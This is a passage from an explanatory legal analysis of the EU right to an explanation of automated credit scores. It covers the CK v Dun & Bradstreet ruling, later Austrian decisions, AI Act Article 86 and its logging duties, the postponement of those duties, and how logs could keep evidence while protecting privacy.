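The Court of Justice decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not readily understand either one. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would state how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

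An invented version of her case shows why the formula alone might not help. Suppose D&B gives up to 100 points each for age, sex and address and takes the average, and the operator requires a score of 70. CK gets 80 points for age, 75 for sex and 25 for an address she left years ago, so her score is 60. Her current address is worth 85 points and would have raised her score to 80. D&B could truthfully tell her that it weighted the three factors equally, but that would not explain either score. If D&B instead told her that an address worth 55 points would have been enough, she would ask which address it had used. She might then discover that D&B had used her old address for the operator's score and her new one for the score it sent her.

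The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The Court did not discuss particular post-hoc methods, but a LIME formula would be hard to defend because it only approximates D&B's model. A counterfactual could pass, but the judgment contains no rule for choosing among several, so D&B could still pick a misleading one.

### Whether she can check the explanation

The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if a company could give a false explanation without anyone noticing. Its expert therefore wanted D&B to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated by the same rule. With that list, someone could have tested whether the stated rule produced her score.

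The Court of Justice gave CK no right to such a list, but it gave her other ways to investigate the contradiction. A separate part of the GDPR entitles her to see her personal data and check that they are correct. If D&B gave her a different credit profile from the one it produced for the operator, she can demand the operator's version, and D&B must explain any difference between the two.

*Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) asks whether the ruling improves transparency. It does for someone in CK's position, who could learn which data counted against her, but it helps much less when a company gives a plausible but false account. CK has a right to an explanation but no clear right to recompute the result, a right the Houston opinion came closer to giving teachers.

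The judgment does not forbid a company from handing over its formula along with a readable explanation. Providing both would be better where the formula is not secret, because a consumer group could use the formula to find errors affecting many people, as lawyers did in Arkansas.

### Who decides on trade secrets

If D&B believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what to disclose by weighing D&B's interest in secrecy against CK's right to know. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, including the scores on the expert's list.

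As a general rule, Austrian law had excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow this, because the authority or court has to weigh each case separately. This is a clear improvement on *Loomis*, where even the judges never saw the formula. But the authority or court also needs the expertise to assess what the company gives it. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert even to work out what to ask for.

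### What Austrian courts did next

The judgment returned CK's case to the Vienna court, which must decide exactly what D&B has to do. On 28 May 2025 another Austrian court, the Federal Administrative Court, applied the ruling to a separate complaint. It ordered a credit agency to explain its scoring within four weeks or face enforcement, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

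That agency had denied making automated decisions. During the proceedings it emerged that in 2016 and 2018 it had sent companies a score of 2.02, meaning "very good creditworthiness". It also claimed trade secrecy but, despite repeated requests, never specified which information was secret or submitted it to the court for review. The person complained in December 2018 and waited more than six years for the order.

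Other decisions favoured people with bad scores. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found that the agency KSV1870 had unlawfully used a fully automated rating that prevented someone from getting an energy contract, and required both KSV1870 and the energy company to explain their decisions (noyb's *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025)). A court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered the agency SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*.

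In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court limited these rights in two rulings on the same day. In the first, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court thought he was entitled to an explanation because a bad score could lead the company's software to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It held that the right exists only if a specific automated decision had a legal or similarly serious effect on him, and the lower court had not established that there had been one.

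CK would pass this test because she knows the operator refused her. But a shopper who never sees the option to pay by invoice may not know that software made a decision about him. The best evidence is in the shop's records, so he may need the shop's decision trail before he can demand an explanation from the credit agency.

The second ruling concerned general economic statistics that an agency used in its scores. The court held that these are not a person's own data merely because the agency used them to calculate a score about him. It left open whether the agency must disclose them when it explains its logic. In the invented example, CK could demand to see the address on file, but might have to argue that the statistics behind the address's 25 points belong in the explanation.

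### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right generally applies only when software alone made the decision, which is why the fourth Uber driver in Amsterdam got no information about the software's logic. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products and their use, does not have this condition. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation using the system. These must cover what part the system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act.

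Article 86 has several conditions:

- The deployer must have based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for credit scoring, hiring and deciding on public benefits. Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
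- No other EU law may already provide the same right. Other laws may also restrict it.

A bank that used a score could not avoid Article 86 by having an employee confirm the refusal. However, the bank would only have to explain the score's role and the main elements of its decision. Article 86 does not expressly require it to state how each input affected the score, which a scorecard would show.

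Patients would also generally have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a diagnosis based on software that reads X-rays, because that software usually falls under the Act's separate rules for regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 also may not cover CK's case, because it applies to decisions taken by the deployer, and D&B ran the scoring software while the operator took the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice solved a similar problem under the GDPR by treating a score as a decision in itself if another company relied heavily on it, but it is uncertain whether courts would extend that reasoning to the AI Act. CK could rely on the GDPR in any case, so the gap matters more to people whose refusals also involved human judgment.

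### What the logs must contain

The Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems and divide the work between the provider, the company that develops the system, and the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
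| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |

Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month period, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Article 12 requires a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (European Commission, *Article 12*). The recorded events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person affected.

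The Act sets a minimum content for only one group, systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Their logs must contain at least:

1. when each use started and ended;
2. the database against which the system checked the input;
3. the input that produced a match;
4. the people who verified the result.

The list is useful, especially its last entry, which could show whether a human took part, but no such minimum applies to a credit score. D&B could argue that a log showing the time of each request, the software version and any errors was enough for monitoring, even though nobody could use it to find out which address had produced CK's score. An authority might disagree, since traceability has to suit the system's purpose, but the text is loose enough to allow D&B's argument. Such a log would also contain far less than the record Mahale proposed for rerunning an agent's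 decisions.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and EN 18229-1 is a European one that also covers transparency and human oversight. Both were drafts in 2025. A provider that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

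### Who may see the logs

The Act gives the affected person no right to see the logs. Providers must give them to a competent authority that makes a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with authorities. CK could use the GDPR to ask for her own data in a log, but not for other people's entries, which she would need to find out whether the same error had affected those people.

Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain any documentation created or kept under the Act if they need it for their work. They have to go through the market surveillance authority, which polices products under the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the authority to ask the provider or deployer for the documentation where necessary. These bodies keep any power they already had to approach a company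 directly.

The same amendment gives the EU's AI Office a stronger power over certain systems, including many built by the company that made the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. A timely order could preserve the logs of a hiring tool whose provider would otherwise delete them after six months. The power generally does not cover systems that banks provide themselves and financial regulators supervise.

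### The logging duties move to December 2027

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to its preamble, the rules were postponed because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

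The delay covers Articles 12, 19 and 26. It also covers the provider's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, and the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change its date. Mahale therefore describes a 16-month gap in which people already have a right to an explanation but nobody has to keep the logs that could support one.

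A deployer in that period might have to explain a score without any right under the Act to learn from the provider how to interpret it. The deployer would probably rely on a post-hoc method or on whatever the provider had agreed to supply. The affected person could not check either against a log.

### Whether Article 86 can work before then

Article 86 applies to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6 makes the listed systems high-risk, with exceptions for those that pose no significant risk, but the amendment postponed that article too, apart from a paragraph about guidelines. Until December 2027, a bank can therefore argue that no system is yet high-risk under Annex III and that nobody can rely on Article 86.

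The reply is that a court can recognise a credit-scoring system from the list without waiting for Article 6. The legislators named the parts of the Act they wanted to postpone, and Article 86 was not among them. Courts also generally avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, and waiting for Article 6 would leave Article 86 without effect for 16 months.

That reply might get past Article 6, but Article 111 is a harder obstacle. Under Article 111, the Act applies to "operators" of high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules start only if the systems' designs later change significantly. The Act's definition of operators includes deployers. Every Annex III system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so on a literal reading no private deployer owes anybody an explanation under Article 86 yet.

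The effect could last much longer than 16 months. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If a bank bought such a system in 2029 and used it to refuse a customer, the customer might still have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

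Article 111 refers to the whole Act, with an exception only for banned practices. A court could still limit it to the rules on how companies design and certify systems, since a bank can explain a decision without redesigning its software. The preamble mostly discusses those rules, but it is not binding. The case against relying on Article 86 now therefore seems stronger than the case for it, and a refused applicant would be unwise to make it her only claim.

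### A right for people refused credit

A person refused a loan has a better option. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, national rules must apply from 20 November 2026 that give consumers three rights when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. They can:

1. obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
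2. give the lender their own view;
3. ask a person to review the assessment and the decision.

These rights apply whether or not the software is high-risk AI, and whether or not it made the decision alone. They would cover the woman described earlier, whose bank refused her because of someone else's missed payment, even though a loan officer confirmed the refusal. If the bank rejected her after consulting a credit database, it would also have to tell her which database it used and what categories of data it considered. She could then trace the false entry to the credit agency, although an American notice might name the missed payment without her having to ask.

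CK would probably not benefit, because the directive does not count an ordinary contract for a continuing service as credit when the customer pays in instalments while the service lasts. She might benefit if the contract also let her pay for a handset over two years.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

CK's dispute was in court by October 2019 and reached its main judgment in February 2025, more than five years later. A company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would have deleted the evidence long before the judgment. But the GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to delete or anonymise it once they no longer need it. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act are subject to data protection law, so the Act does not justify keeping everything indefinitely.

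The logs would create considerable privacy risks. A complete log of credit checks would show where millions of people had applied for contracts, what the companies knew about them and which companies turned them down. A thief or the agency itself could exploit this information. The American scorecard described earlier deducted points for recent credit applications, so a log kept to protect applicants could also be used against them. The law should therefore restrict the use of the logs to checking and correcting decisions.

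Companies could store less by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. An agency might keep the full record of a refusal until the deadline for challenging it has passed, and suspend deletion as soon as someone complains. It could keep records of successful applications for less time, although a regulator would still need a sample of them to compare with the refusals. The agency doesn't need to copy a whole credit file into the log if it can reliably recover the version it used.

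Deletion seems to conflict with a tamper-evident log, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The problem disappears if the chain contains a fingerprint of each record instead of the record itself:

c(i) = H(record i, r(i)) and h(i) = H(h(i−1), c(i)).

Here c(i) is a commitment like the one for a secret rule, with the random number r(i) stored beside the record. When the period ends, the agency deletes the record and r(i) but keeps c(i), so anyone can still verify the chain. Once the record is deleted, nobody can review the decision. The agency should also log each deletion with its reason, so that an auditor can distinguish routine deletion from the destruction of evidence.

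Testing for discrimination creates a similar conflict. Finding out whether a score disadvantages an ethnic minority usually requires data about ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The European Parliament and Council widened an exception so that deployers, as well as providers, may use such data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. Providers and deployers may not give other parties access to the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

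These limits protect people from misuse but also make it harder for an outsider to repeat the test. A company should at least record the method, the model version and the results for each group, so a regulator can judge whether the test was sound.

### What CK and a regulator could obtain

The comparison below assumes that D&B and the operator both cooperate. It also assumes that the trail records the data, the scores and the decision, which is more than Article 12 clearly requires.

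| Design | What CK could obtain | What a regulator could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | A change in her data that would have reversed the refusal, such as a different address. She could not tell whether D&B had left out a more important factor. | The model itself, to check that the stated change really reverses the result and to look for others that D&B left out. |
| Self-explaining score | Her points for each factor and the operator's pass mark, unless an authority or court accepts that some of this is a trade secret. | The whole formula, in confidence if necessary, to recalculate her score and compare the rule with the law. |
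| Decision trail | The address D&B used, the score it sent the operator and the date. She could prove that the data were out of date or that D&B had sent her a different score. | The same facts for every customer, to find others with the same error and test whether the scores disadvantage a group, provided the companies have not yet deleted the records. |
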